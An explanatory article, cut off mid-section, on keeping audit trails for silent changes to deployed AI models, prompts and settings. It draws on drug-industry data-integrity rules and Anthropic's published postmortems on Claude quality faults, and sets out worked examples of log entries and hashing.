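# Audit trails for silent changes to deployed AI models, prompts and settings

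## What a silent change is, and what drug makers mean by an audit trail

An audit trail is a secure, automatic, time-stamped record of who changed what in a computer system, when, and why. Drug makers have worked under detailed rules for such records for decades. Companies that run AI models need similar records because they can change a model on their own servers at any time, while users see only its answers. A chatbot that refused a question on Monday may answer it on Tuesday because an engineer edited its instructions, because the company replaced the underlying model, or because chance produced a different wording. Users cannot tell which of these happened, but the company can if its systems recorded any change at the time and nobody has rewritten the record since.

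### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a customer types a billing question into a telephone company's support chat. The telephone company (the operator) built the chat on a model it rents from an AI company (the provider). The question first reaches the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and sets its defaults. The harness puts the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before the customer's message. It may also add earlier messages, the customer's account record and a list of tools the model can call. If an engineer halves the number of earlier messages the harness keeps, the answers can change even though the model is the same.

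A safety filter, often a smaller model trained to classify text, then scores the message and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering that threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 makes the filter block more messages. A second filter may check the answer before it reaches the user.

Operators often send requests to an alias, a name that the provider can point at a different version of the model, rather than to a snapshot, which is a fixed version. Some providers also use a router that sends simple-looking questions to a cheap model and harder ones to a large one, so two customers using the same product at the same time may get answers from different models.

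Each model consists of its weights, the learned numbers used to compute a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the input text. A weight swap replaces one set of weights with another. The new set can come from further training or from storing the same numbers at lower precision to save memory, which can change some answers slightly.

Sampling settings govern how the system draws a token from those scores. The best known is temperature, T. If token i has score z_i, the system picks it with probability

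p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

With two candidate tokens scoring 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. Changing one number in a settings file therefore changes how varied the model's answers are. Another setting, reasoning effort, controls how much working the model generates before it answers. Less working makes answers quicker and cheaper but tends to reduce accuracy on hard questions.

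If the model's output calls for a tool, such as a look-up of the customer's last bill, the harness runs it and feeds the result back to the model, sometimes many times before the customer sees a reply. To reconstruct that reply, an investigator would need a manifest, which is a record of the exact version of every component that produced it. It's possible that no single company has the whole record, because the operator controls its own system prompt and harness, while the provider controls the weights, the router and usually some filters and instructions of its own.

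### Deliberate, accidental and unauthorised changes

A silent change is a change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour and that the company does not announce to those who rely on it. The change only has to be capable of altering behaviour, because nobody knows beforehand whether it will. A one-word edit to a system prompt may make no difference in a thousand test conversations and a large difference in the next. A change can still be silent if the company announces it only to some of the people affected. For example, a telephone company that uses a provider's model may see a change listed in the provider's notes for developers, while its customers never hear of it. Sometimes the people left out are the company's own staff, such as a safety team that tested last week's configuration and believes it is still running.

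A provider may leave a change unannounced without any bad intent. Publishing a filter's exact threshold would help people evade it, and few users want a notice for every corrected comma. A provider may lower the default reasoning effort to save computing costs, with the responsible manager's approval, and not mention it. This is a deliberate silent change, and later readers of the record will most want to know why it was made.

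Accidental changes are harder to record. An engineer who updates the harness to fix a display fault may also cut off the start of long conversations without noticing. Nobody logs an effect they haven't noticed, so the system has to record the update instead. An unauthorised change is one made without the approval that the company's rules require, such as the edits to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok that xAI called unauthorised. The person responsible may well have acted deliberately and may prefer that no entry exists, so a log that they can edit is of little use.

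### Why drug records, and what the laboratory does

Drug manufacturing is a useful comparison because the firm that profits from a good result also keeps the record of it. A drug maker can lose a whole batch if a test fails, and it runs the test in its own laboratory, on its own computers. An AI company that wants to show its model has not become worse is in much the same position, although a drug maker finishes a batch before anyone takes the drug, while an AI company can change a chatbot in mid-conversation. The rules for drug makers are called good manufacturing practice (GMP). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the US version, current good manufacturing practice (CGMP).

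Many of the FDA's findings about records concern chromatography, a laboratory technique. To measure how much active ingredient a tablet holds, an analyst dissolves the tablet and injects a small measured volume of the liquid into an instrument. A pump pushes the liquid through a packed column, where the ingredients travel at different speeds, and a detector at the far end traces a peak as each one emerges. The area under a peak is proportional to the amount of the ingredient. The analyst usually programmes a sequence, a list of injections that the instrument runs automatically, with standards of known strength among the samples from the batch. Software then integrates each peak by drawing a baseline under it and computing the area above that line.

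In an invented example, redrawing that baseline turns a failing result into a passing one. A standard at 100 per cent of the labelled dose gives an area of 2,000 units and the sample gives 1,880, so the tablet holds 94 per cent of its dose. If the specification allows 95 to 105 per cent, the result is out of specification and the firm has to investigate. If the analyst redraws the baseline so that the sample's area comes to 1,910, the same injection yields 95.5 per cent and passes. There can be honest reasons to reprocess a badly drawn peak, so an inspector needs to see both versions. In its guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the FDA notes that the software used to process peaks can make them look smaller or larger. The agency also prohibits "testing into compliance", or testing one sample after another until one passes, and objects to firms disguising this by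 running real samples as trial injections.

### The American rules

The US drug manufacturing regulation 21 CFR 211.68(b) dates from 1978 and has since been amended. Its current text is in *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The regulation allows only authorised personnel to change a master production and control record, which contains the approved instructions for making and testing a product. The firm must check its computers' inputs and outputs for accuracy, at a frequency that depends on how complex and reliable the system is. It must also keep backup data that are exact, complete and safe from alteration, accidental erasure or loss. The FDA takes "backup" to mean a true copy kept for the whole retention period, not a temporary copy made in case of a crash.

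The system prompt and other settings are the closest thing an AI deployment has to a master record, since one edit to them affects every later answer. But 211.68(b) does not mention an audit trail. A firm could restrict changes to authorised people and still have no history of what they did.

21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records and signatures, covers that history. Its audit-trail clause, 11.10(e), appears in the eCFR under *Controls for closed systems*. In a closed system, the people responsible for the records also control access to them. The clause is three sentences long and breaks down as follows.

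- The trail must be "secure", so that the people whose actions it records cannot quietly alter it.
- It must be "computer-generated". The system writes the entry, and nobody has to remember to.
- It must be "time-stamped" and must "independently record" the date and time of what operators do, which leaves the operator no choice over what goes in.
- It covers actions that create, modify or delete a record. A log of edits alone would miss the file that someone removed.
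- A change must not obscure earlier information. The old value stays readable, like a word on paper with a single line through it.
- The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record that it describes.
- The FDA must be able to review and copy it.

The clause does not require anyone to record the reason for a change or to read the trail, though an outsider might expect both. Its phrase "operator entries and actions" fits a laboratory analyst better than a script that updates ten thousand servers overnight.

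The FDA's 2018 guidance fills some of these gaps. It makes recommendations rather than binding rules, though many of its answers rest on regulations that are binding. Under the FDA's definition, an audit trail must allow someone to reconstruct the course of events. For a chromatography run, it includes the user's name, the date and time, the integration parameters, and the details of any reprocessing and the reason for it. Audit trails also cover system-level events, such as attempts to log in or rename a file.

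The FDA says that whoever reviews a record should review its audit trail at the same time and just as often. In a drug firm, much of this review falls to the quality unit, the department independent of production that must approve or reject each batch. The firm must also give the quality unit any results it has discarded for good scientific reasons, along with the investigation that justified discarding them. Administrator rights should go to people who are not responsible for the content of the records, and nobody who can change data may share a login.

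The guidance sums up these demands in a test the industry calls ALCOA: data should be "attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate". The test applies fairly directly to AI. Suppose an engineer shortens the support chat's system prompt at 14:05. The log entry is attributable if it names the engineer and not a shared account called "deploy". It is legible if a reviewer can still read the old and new wording years later, without software the company has since retired. It is contemporaneous if it was recorded at 14:05, not reconstructed from memory on Friday. It is original if it is the entry the system first wrote, or a faithful copy, and not a summary in a slide deck. Accuracy is probably the hardest of the five for an AI company, because the prompt in its files may differ from the prompt some of its servers are still using.

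### Annex 11, old and new

The European Union's counterpart is Annex 11 to its GMP guidelines, which covers computerised systems. According to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *New Annex 11* (2011), the present version took effect on 30 June 2011. Its audit-trail clause only requires firms to give "consideration", based on a risk assessment, to building an audit trail into a system (European Commission, 2011).

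A much stricter draft of *Annex 11* followed in July 2025. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates align their standards. The draft has a separate section on audit trails, with ten numbered paragraphs.

| | European Commission, 2011 (clause 9) | PIC/S draft, 2025 (section 12) |
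|---|---|---|
| Is a trail necessary? | The firm considers it, after a risk assessment | Yes, wherever users can create, change or delete data, settings or access rights |
| Contents | GMP-relevant changes and deletions, with the reason | All manual user interactions: user and role, old and new value, date and time; the system prompts for the reason |
| Switching it off | No provision | Locked on; no user can edit it; any change to its settings or to the system clock leaves an entry |
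| Review | "Regularly" | By people not directly involved in the work, under a written procedure, normally before the batch goes out |
| Copies | In a generally intelligible form | Complete, electronic and searchable |

Even the draft leaves a gap when applied to AI, because its audit trail covers *manual* interactions and so leaves out an automated release process. Both the draft and the 2011 text treat changes to the system itself separately, under change control. The 2011 text requires firms to make these changes only in a controlled manner and under a defined procedure. The draft adds that periodic reviews should catch undocumented changes, for instance by auditing the configuration. A drug firm can separate the audit trail from change control because its computers only help make the product, such as a tablet. In an AI deployment, the configuration is a large part of the product, so a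 log of silent changes has to serve both purposes.

Another paragraph of the draft might also apply to model aliases. Under it, a drug firm that relies on an outside service provider should have a contract that specifies how new versions of the system are released and whether the firm can test them first.

The final text has not appeared. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that the drafting group had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to review. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of giving the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance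 Launchpad* still described the revision as a work in progress. Until the Commission publishes a new version, the 2011 text applies, and the right-hand column shows provisions that inspectors want but cannot yet enforce.

### From an inspection to an import alert

In the United States, enforcement begins with a plant inspection. FDA investigators may read and copy any record that CGMP requires, including an e-mail that authorises the release of a batch. According to the FDA's website, if they see conditions they judge may violate the law, they give the firm's management a Form 483 at the end of the inspection. The form lists their observations and is not a final finding. The FDA decides later whether a practice breaks the law, according to its *Inspection Classification Definitions*.

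At that stage the FDA weighs the form with the investigators' fuller written report, the evidence from the site and the firm's response, according to *FDA Form 483 Frequently Asked Questions* (2014), a copy of the FDA's answers from the consultancy Barry A. Friedman PhD LLC. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf writes in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483* that firms have 15 business days to respond. The FDA has issued draft guidance on how to write a response, and a legal summary on Mondaq quotes the agency's view that the response may be "the primary or a key component" in deciding on further action.

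If the FDA concludes that the violations are significant, it can send a warning letter, which it also publishes. A warning letter is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a Form 483 because the agency has by then considered the firm's side. The FDA can also issue an import alert against a foreign plant, sometimes before sending a warning letter. The alert allows border staff to detain the firm's products without examining each shipment. The FDA reports that data-integrity violations have led to warning letters, import alerts and consent decrees, which are settlements that a court enforces.

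Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it fall short of CGMP, even if the drug itself has no defect. The FDA can therefore act over a deleted injection or a disabled audit trail without first showing that any patient was harmed.

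## Deciding which changes must be logged

A company that wants to log silent changes must first decide what counts as a change. It can test its definition by checking whether the log would have recorded past changes that caused faults. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of six such faults, three from 2025 and three from 2026.

### Three changes to Claude Code

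Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, which reads, writes and runs code in a developer's own environment. In March and April 2026, many heavy users complained that it had got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they found it ignored instructions, took bad shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some people suspected Anthropic of quietly saving computing power. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, made while the models' weights stayed the same.

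The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed to have frozen. Anthropic had found in internal tests that medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much quicker on most tasks, and it judged the decline worth the gain in speed. Users disagreed, and on 7 April Anthropic restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

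Anthropic had told users about the effort change. The release note for that version, preserved in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, announces the new default and explains how to change it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News as bcherny that a dialog box had also explained the change and let people opt out. So the change was not silent in the way the next fault was, but the notice did not reach everyone. One user replied to Cherny that they had learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day's work. The release note also mentions only Opus 4.6, for two kinds of subscriber, while Anthropic's later account says Sonnet 4.6 was affected too. Anthropic continued to announce defaults. Its developer digest *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026) gives the default effort of the newly released Opus 4.8.

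The second change shipped on 26 March and contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of the conversation to make the next request cheaper. If the user is away for more than an hour, that copy expires and the server must process the whole conversation again when they return. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, at that point, to make resuming quicker and cheaper, but the code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session.

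If a developer took a lunch break, the session would therefore still contain the model's edits from the morning but not its reasoning for them, and its newer reasoning would also be cleared as the afternoon went on. The model became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also kept the stored copies from matching, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

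The faulty code had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case but which were routine for some customers. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title, counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he did more prompting in them than in fresh ones. Two unrelated changes also hid the bug from investigators. One was an internal experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

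The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3 per cent drop from the added line for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. The original tests were too narrow, and a drop of that size is hard to detect without a large sample. Anthropic also says the harm came from the line in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the line alone might have shown a smaller drop.

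Even the removal of the brevity instructions is in some dispute. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found them in the prompt afterwards. A record of the exact text that each version sent to the model could settle the question, which one user's reading can't.

### How three faults came to look like one

Going by Anthropic's dates, only the first two of the three changes overlapped, although people often describe all three as overlapping. From 26 March to 7 April, a session could have reduced effort, lost reasoning, both or neither, depending on the user's settings and whether they had taken a long break. The length limit came six days after the bug fix, on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed worse code that week could have blamed the new model. To outsiders, the complaints continued from March into late April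 while their content kept changing. Anthropic says the result "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", which it could not at first tell apart from the usual variation in feedback.

Laurenzo had tried to measure the decline. According to InfoQ, the analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls found that Claude had moved from reading files first to editing them straight away, with less reasoning. Cherny answered that Anthropic had recently stopped showing the model's reasoning in the interface, so stored transcripts would appear to contain less of it than the model had produced. This objection weakens the finding about reasoning but not the one about reading and editing, which is based on tool calls. The display change made an outside check harder to interpret, even though it didn't affect what the model did.

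The log that investigators needed can be pieced together from Anthropic's account, Cherny's reply and the release note.

| Date in 2026 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 released; it decides for itself how long to think |
| February (exact day uncertain) | Interface stops showing the model's reasoning |
| 4 March | Default effort goes from high to medium; users who had fixed their version at Opus 4 or 4.1 move to Opus 4.6 |
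| 26 March | Harness clears old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour |
| 7 April | Default effort returns to high |
| 10 April | Fix to the clearing of reasoning |
| 16 April | Length limits added to system prompt; Opus 4.7 released |
| 20 April | Length limits removed |

The message-queuing experiment also belongs in the list, but Anthropic has not given its dates. With this list, an investigator whose reports of forgetfulness all dated from the end of March onwards would have had one obvious entry to check first. Reports that began in early March would have suggested a different entry. Staff who could not reproduce the fault would also have seen that their own sessions were part of an experiment.

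The log entry for 26 March would have described what the engineers meant the code to do, so somebody would still have had to resume an idle session to find the bug. Anthropic already had some of the records such a log would contain, since it mentions the pull requests (proposed code changes) that introduced the bug. It does not say whether anyone could see changes to code, prompts, defaults and experiments together in date order.

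The date of a change can be unclear. Cherny dated the effort change to 3 March, while the company dated it to 4 March. The difference may only reflect time zones, or the gap between approving a change and releasing it. But if another change had gone out on 3 March, it would have mattered which date was right.

### When weights and prompt stay the same

Anthropic's experience in the late summer of 2025 suggests that a log of a company's models and prompts is not enough. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. Anthropic traced none of them to new weights or a new system prompt.

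On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version, which could take in a million tokens at once. At first the error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The router tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so the same people were affected repeatedly. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. For customers who reached the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, the share peaked at only 0.18 per cent.

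The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

Faulty token selection was the hardest to find. Before drawing a token, the sampling code narrows the candidates to the most likely ones, which Anthropic identified with a fast approximate method. Since December 2024 it had also used a workaround for an occasional fault in which a token went missing. In late August engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, mistakenly believing that they had fixed the underlying cause. They had fixed a different problem, and removing the workaround exposed a fault in the fast method, which sometimes dropped the most probable token. If two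 candidates have probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent and the first is dropped, the system picks the second every time. Whether the fault appeared depended on how many requests the server was processing together, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic said each fault produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company did not immediately connect the two. McAllister says it had no clear way to link users' reports to recent infrastructure changes. Anthropic also took time to work out who was affected. On 9 September, its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two models as affected by one fault, and three days later it added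 a third, Opus 3. A log of which models each software build had reached would have shown immediately which ones were affected.

Software on the user's computer can have similar effects. In an unconfirmed report on Google's developer forum, *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a user describes long tasks being cut short after an update to a programming tool. The user went back to the old version, updated again and downgraded again, keeping the same model and prompts. The fault disappeared with each downgrade and returned with the update.

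### Everything, or only what seems to matter

One option is to log only changes that someone judges material, meaning likely to affect behaviour in a way users would care about. This keeps the log short enough for people to write a proper reason for each entry. In Anthropic's cases, the rule would have caught the change to the effort setting, which Cherny called important. It would probably also have caught the length limit and the new sampling code, because both were meant to change the model's output, although the entry for the sampling code might not have mentioned a workaround that the code's developers thought obsolete.

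This rule would very likely have missed the routine load-balancing change. It might also have missed the clearing of old reasoning, which looked like an efficiency measure. Nobody would have assessed the wrong TPU configuration, because nobody knew it was wrong. Investigators most needed a log in these cases, because no one expected the model's behaviour to change. The rule also leaves the judgement with people who usually want to ship, and an engineer making an unauthorised change can decide that it's minor.

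Logging everything avoids that judgement but produces many entries. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a sprint in August 2026 in which Anthropic shipped 3,000 changes, or more than 200 a day. At two kilobytes an entry, the log would take up only about six megabytes, but reading it would be difficult. Most of those changes presumably had no effect on the model's answers. But two of the three Claude Code faults also began as attempts to cut waiting time, so a company can't safely leave a change out of the log just because it was meant to improve speed.

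A policy of logging "everything" also needs a limit. A workable one is to log any change to a version, rule or setting that can affect what happens between the user's message and the reply. Conditions that vary by themselves, such as load, belong in the manifest for each response, if the company records them at all. For example, the number of requests that a server processes together affected the token-selection fault, but it changes constantly with traffic, so logging every change would be impractical.

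Within that boundary, it seems best to log every change automatically and use materiality to decide how closely to review it. The draft Annex 11 from PIC/S treats computer systems in drug plants in much the same way. It applies change control to every change but reserves renewed validation (testing that the system still does its job) for significant changes that may affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. It says that reviewing every audit-trail entry "may not be effective" and calls for reviews targeted by risk. It also calls for firms to assess the combined effect of several changes, the kind of effect Anthropic described in its April prompt.

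An important entry can still be hard to find in a complete log. The load-balancing change on 29 August 2025 might have been one line among hundreds, and an investigator who suspected the model would have had no reason to read it. But the investigator could return to the entry after starting to suspect another cause, which would be impossible if the change had never been logged.

### Changes that nobody makes by hand

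The draft Annex 11 is less helpful on what should trigger an entry, because its audit trail covers only "manual user interactions". That focus makes sense in a drug laboratory, where the main worry is an analyst who changes data to get a different result. Change control covers all other changes, but it works only if people follow the procedures.

A trail that records only users' manual actions misses changes made by automatic updates. The release that lowered Claude Code's default effort also withdrew two older models, Opus 4 and 4.1, from the tool on Anthropic's own API. According to NewReleases' copy of the release note, Claude Code automatically moved users who had pinned either model to Opus 4.6. An update can also weaken the controls around the records. At Ava Inc., one let users bypass access restrictions.

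A person at the provider may approve a release, but software then spreads it across the servers. McAllister dates the fix for the 2025 routing error to 4 September and the end of its rollout to 18 September. During those two weeks, a customer got the fix only if an updated server handled the request. A log entry that recorded only the engineer's approval would therefore have the wrong date for many customers.

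Scheduled jobs can change settings without any manual action. Suppose an engineer wrote a program a year ago that runs every night and uses the previous day's traffic to decide which questions the router should send to a cheaper model. The routing rule may change every day, but a log of manual actions would contain only one entry, from last year. The job should therefore create a log entry whenever it changes a rule or value.

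The harness can also switch models within a conversation. Users on Reddit complained that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and InfoQ notes that these handoffs were visible only in detailed technical logs. Recording every handoff in the change log would be useless. The change log should record the rule for handing off tasks, and the manifest should record which model did the work.

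Experiments need the same split between log and manifest. An engineer starts a test by hand, but software assigns each user to a version, often at random. The affected group may be small. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of growth described one disputed change, apparently to its subscription plans, as a test on about 2 per cent of new sign-ups. The log should record when the experiment started and ended, what its versions were and what share of users got each. The manifest should record which version each response came from, because otherwise users who get different answers can't find out why.

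AI models now make some of the changes. Wang and colleagues write that Claude took part in every discussion thread of their sprint. If a model writes a change and a release system installs it, the phrase "manual user interactions" does not clearly cover the event. The log must still record it.

The triggers in the table avoid these gaps because software can detect them without a person judging whether a change matters. Several rely on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes.

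| Type of change | Trigger for logging | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, including lower-precision copies | A server loads a file with a new hash | Release of Opus 4.7 |
| Aliases and fixed versions | A name, or a user's chosen version, leads to a different model | Users of Opus 4 and 4.1 moved to Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Any character changes in the text sent to the model | Length limits, 16 April 2026 |
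| Default settings, such as effort and temperature | A new value, a new group of users it applies to, or a new model with its own default | Effort lowered, 4 March 2026 |
| Handling of context | A new version of the code that keeps, shortens or clears the conversation | Clearing of old reasoning, 26 March 2026 |
| Routing and handing over of tasks | A rule changes, or the share of requests reaching a group of servers moves past a set limit | Load balancing, 29 August 2025 |
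| Serving software and hardware | A new build, chip type or configuration reaches its first server, and again when it reaches the last | TPU configuration and sampling code, August 2025 |
| Safety filters | A new filter version or threshold | Threshold lowered from 0.8 to 0.6 (invented) |
| Experiments | Start, end, or a change in the versions or in who gets them | Message-queuing test, spring 2026 |
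| Scheduled jobs | A run leaves a different rule or value from the one it found | Nightly update of a router (invented) |
| Display of output | A release alters what users can see of the model's work | Reasoning hidden, February 2026 |
| Fixes and reversals | The same trigger as for the original change, with a link to its entry | Length limits removed, 20 April 2026 |

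## Writing the log entry

When software detects a change, it should write an entry that a stranger could understand years later. For an AI deployment, the entry should have nine fields, which expand on the who, what, when and why in the EU's draft Annex 11.

| Field | What goes in it | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The person's own account and role, plus the name of any script or AI agent that did the work | Software, from the login |
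| Approver | The account that approved this exact new value | Software, when the approver signs |
| Old value | The full earlier text or setting; for large files, a hash and a storage location | Software |
| New value | The same details for the replacement | Software |
| Time | Date and time in UTC, for the first server and the last | Software |
| Reason | The problem, the evidence for it and the expected effect | A person |
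| Share of traffic | The measured share of requests and of users, and which service they were using | Software |
| Tests relied on | Results, including failures, and what the approver made of them | Software attaches results; a person explains them |
| How to reverse it | Where the old version is, how long a reversal takes and its side effects | Software gives the location; a person describes side effects |

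The software should read the old and new values from the servers, not from the engineer's files. If a scheduled job or an AI agent made the change, the author field also needs the name of the person responsible for it.

An approval should apply to one exact version. Under the EU draft, a record that someone alters after signing must "clearly appear as unsigned". A release system can enforce this by storing the hash of the text the approver saw. If an engineer then adds a sentence, the hashes no longer match and the release stops. The draft also calls for systems to prompt signers to state the meaning of their signature, such as review or approval.

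Times should be in UTC, because entries in local time could put two changes in the wrong order. For example, 5 p.m. on 3 March in San Francisco is 01:00 UTC on 4 March. Local clocks in many places also repeat an hour every autumn, which makes local times within that hour ambiguous.

The entry should give the measured share of both requests and users that the change reached, since a release may reach more people than the engineer planned. If a router sends a random 5 per cent of requests to a new model, a user who sends 20 requests has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. If the router instead picks 5 per cent of users and keeps them on the new model, the other 95 per cent never reach it.

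### Three entries for one support chat

Suppose the telephone company has moved its support chat to a model on its own servers, so it makes every change itself. The names, figures and hashes below are fictional, and each hash is shortened to its first eight characters. The last row gives the manifest's hash before and after the change.

| Entry 1048 | System prompt, one line |
|---|---|
| Author | Amina Okafor, support engineer |
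| Approver | Daniel Reyes, head of billing support |
| Old value | "Customers can dispute a bill for up to 30 days." (prompt hash e05b38f1) |
| New value | "Customers can dispute a bill for up to 60 days." (prompt hash 3a96c40d) |
| Time (UTC) | 4 November 2026, 14:05:09 on the first server, 14:11:40 on the last |
| Reason | The company extended the deadline on 1 November. Since then the chat has wrongly told 14 customers that they were too late (ticket 5521). Every answer about deadlines should now give 60 days. |
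| Share of traffic | All requests and all users of the support chat |
| Tests relied on | We reran 200 past billing chats, and none gave the old deadline. Twelve answers changed in other ways; Okafor read them and found no errors. |
| How to reverse it | Restore prompt version 211 (about six minutes). This would bring back the wrong deadline. |
| Manifest hash | 4be09f37 → c2718ad5 |

With this entry, staff handling a complaint can see when the wrong answers stopped. They can also see that for six and a half minutes a customer might have received either deadline.

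The second entry covers new weights, which the company also stores at lower precision, so each weight is rounded. If the storage format allows steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 0.41. Each rounding error is tiny, but together they can change which of two candidate tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher.

| Entry 1049 | Model weights and numerical precision |
|---|---|
| Author | Jonas Lindqvist, machine-learning engineer |
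| Approver | Priya Nair, head of model quality |
| Old value | support-7: 30 billion weights at 16 bits each, 60 GB (9c41e7d2) |
| New value | support-8: 30 billion weights at 8 bits each, 30 GB (f6027bb8) |
| Time (UTC) | 10 November 2026, 09:30:02 on the first server, 09:52:47 on the last |
| Reason | Training: support-7 often gets roaming charges wrong, and 31 per cent of October's complaints were about them. Precision: the smaller files need half the memory, which saves money. |
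| Share of traffic | 5 per cent of customers, at random, who send 5.2 per cent of requests. A new entry will record any increase. |
| Tests relied on | Correct answers to 10,000 billing questions: support-7 at 16 bits, 91.2 per cent; support-8 at 16 bits, 93.0 per cent; support-8 at 8 bits, 92.4 per cent |
| How to reverse it | Load support-7, which we will keep until November 2027 (40 minutes; rehearsed on 6 November). Open chats would switch models midway. |
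| Manifest hash | For these customers only: c2718ad5 → 08e3d9f4 |

Because this entry combines two changes, the engineers also tested the new weights at the old precision. The training added 1.8 percentage points and the compression seems to have cost 0.6. The second figure could be chance. For two scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.930 × 0.070 + 0.924 × 0.076) / 10,000] ≈ 0.0037,

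or 0.37 points, and the drop is only 1.6 times that. Both versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be a sharper test, and the entry should link to the individual answers. Without the middle score, a reader would see only a gain of 1.2 points and have no reason to ask about the compression.

Two further entries, 1050 and 1051, move the remaining customers to support-8. The next change lowers the reasoning effort.

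| Entry 1052 | Default reasoning effort |
|---|---|
| Author | The coding agent release-helper, on instructions from Tom Weller, product engineer |
| Approver | Priya Nair, head of model quality |
| Old value | High for all questions (settings hash 17fd62ab) |
| New value | Medium; high for questions about more than one bill (settings hash a84c1e60) |
| Time (UTC) | 24 November 2026, 16:20:31 on the first server, 16:24:05 on the last |
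| Reason | To cut waiting times and costs. Half of all answers take more than 11 seconds, and 18 per cent of customers leave before one arrives. We expect half to arrive within 6 seconds and computing costs to fall by a quarter. |
| Share of traffic | 88 per cent of requests now get medium effort; 97 per cent of users have sent at least one of them |
| Tests relied on | Correct answers to 10,000 billing questions fell from 92.4 to 92.1 per cent. An earlier trial used medium effort for everything. In that trial, questions about several bills fell from 84 to 77 per cent, below our limit of 82. |
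| How to reverse it | Restore settings version 58 (four minutes). Waits and costs would go back up. |
| Manifest hash | 08e3d9f4 → 6b15f2c7 |

The failed trial explains the exception for customers with several bills. An engineer who later wants to simplify the setting can see what would go wrong. A similar note might have helped Anthropic's engineers before they removed the sampling workaround in August 2025. The EU draft also lets a drug firm start using a system that has missed some test criteria, but only with a documented assessment that the shortfall won't affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity.

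### Combining the hashes

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", they begin with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the first eight characters to ef537f25.

To get one hash for the whole deployment, software first hashes each component. It then lists the components' names and hashes in a fixed order and format, and hashes the list:

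M = H(name₁, h₁; name₂, h₂; … ; nameₖ, hₖ), where hᵢ = H(componentᵢ).

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the same method for the files of a single model. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with contributors from Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The components must stay in a fixed order because reordering them would change the hash. For very large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately, which computers can do in parallel.

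In entry 1048, the list changes as follows.

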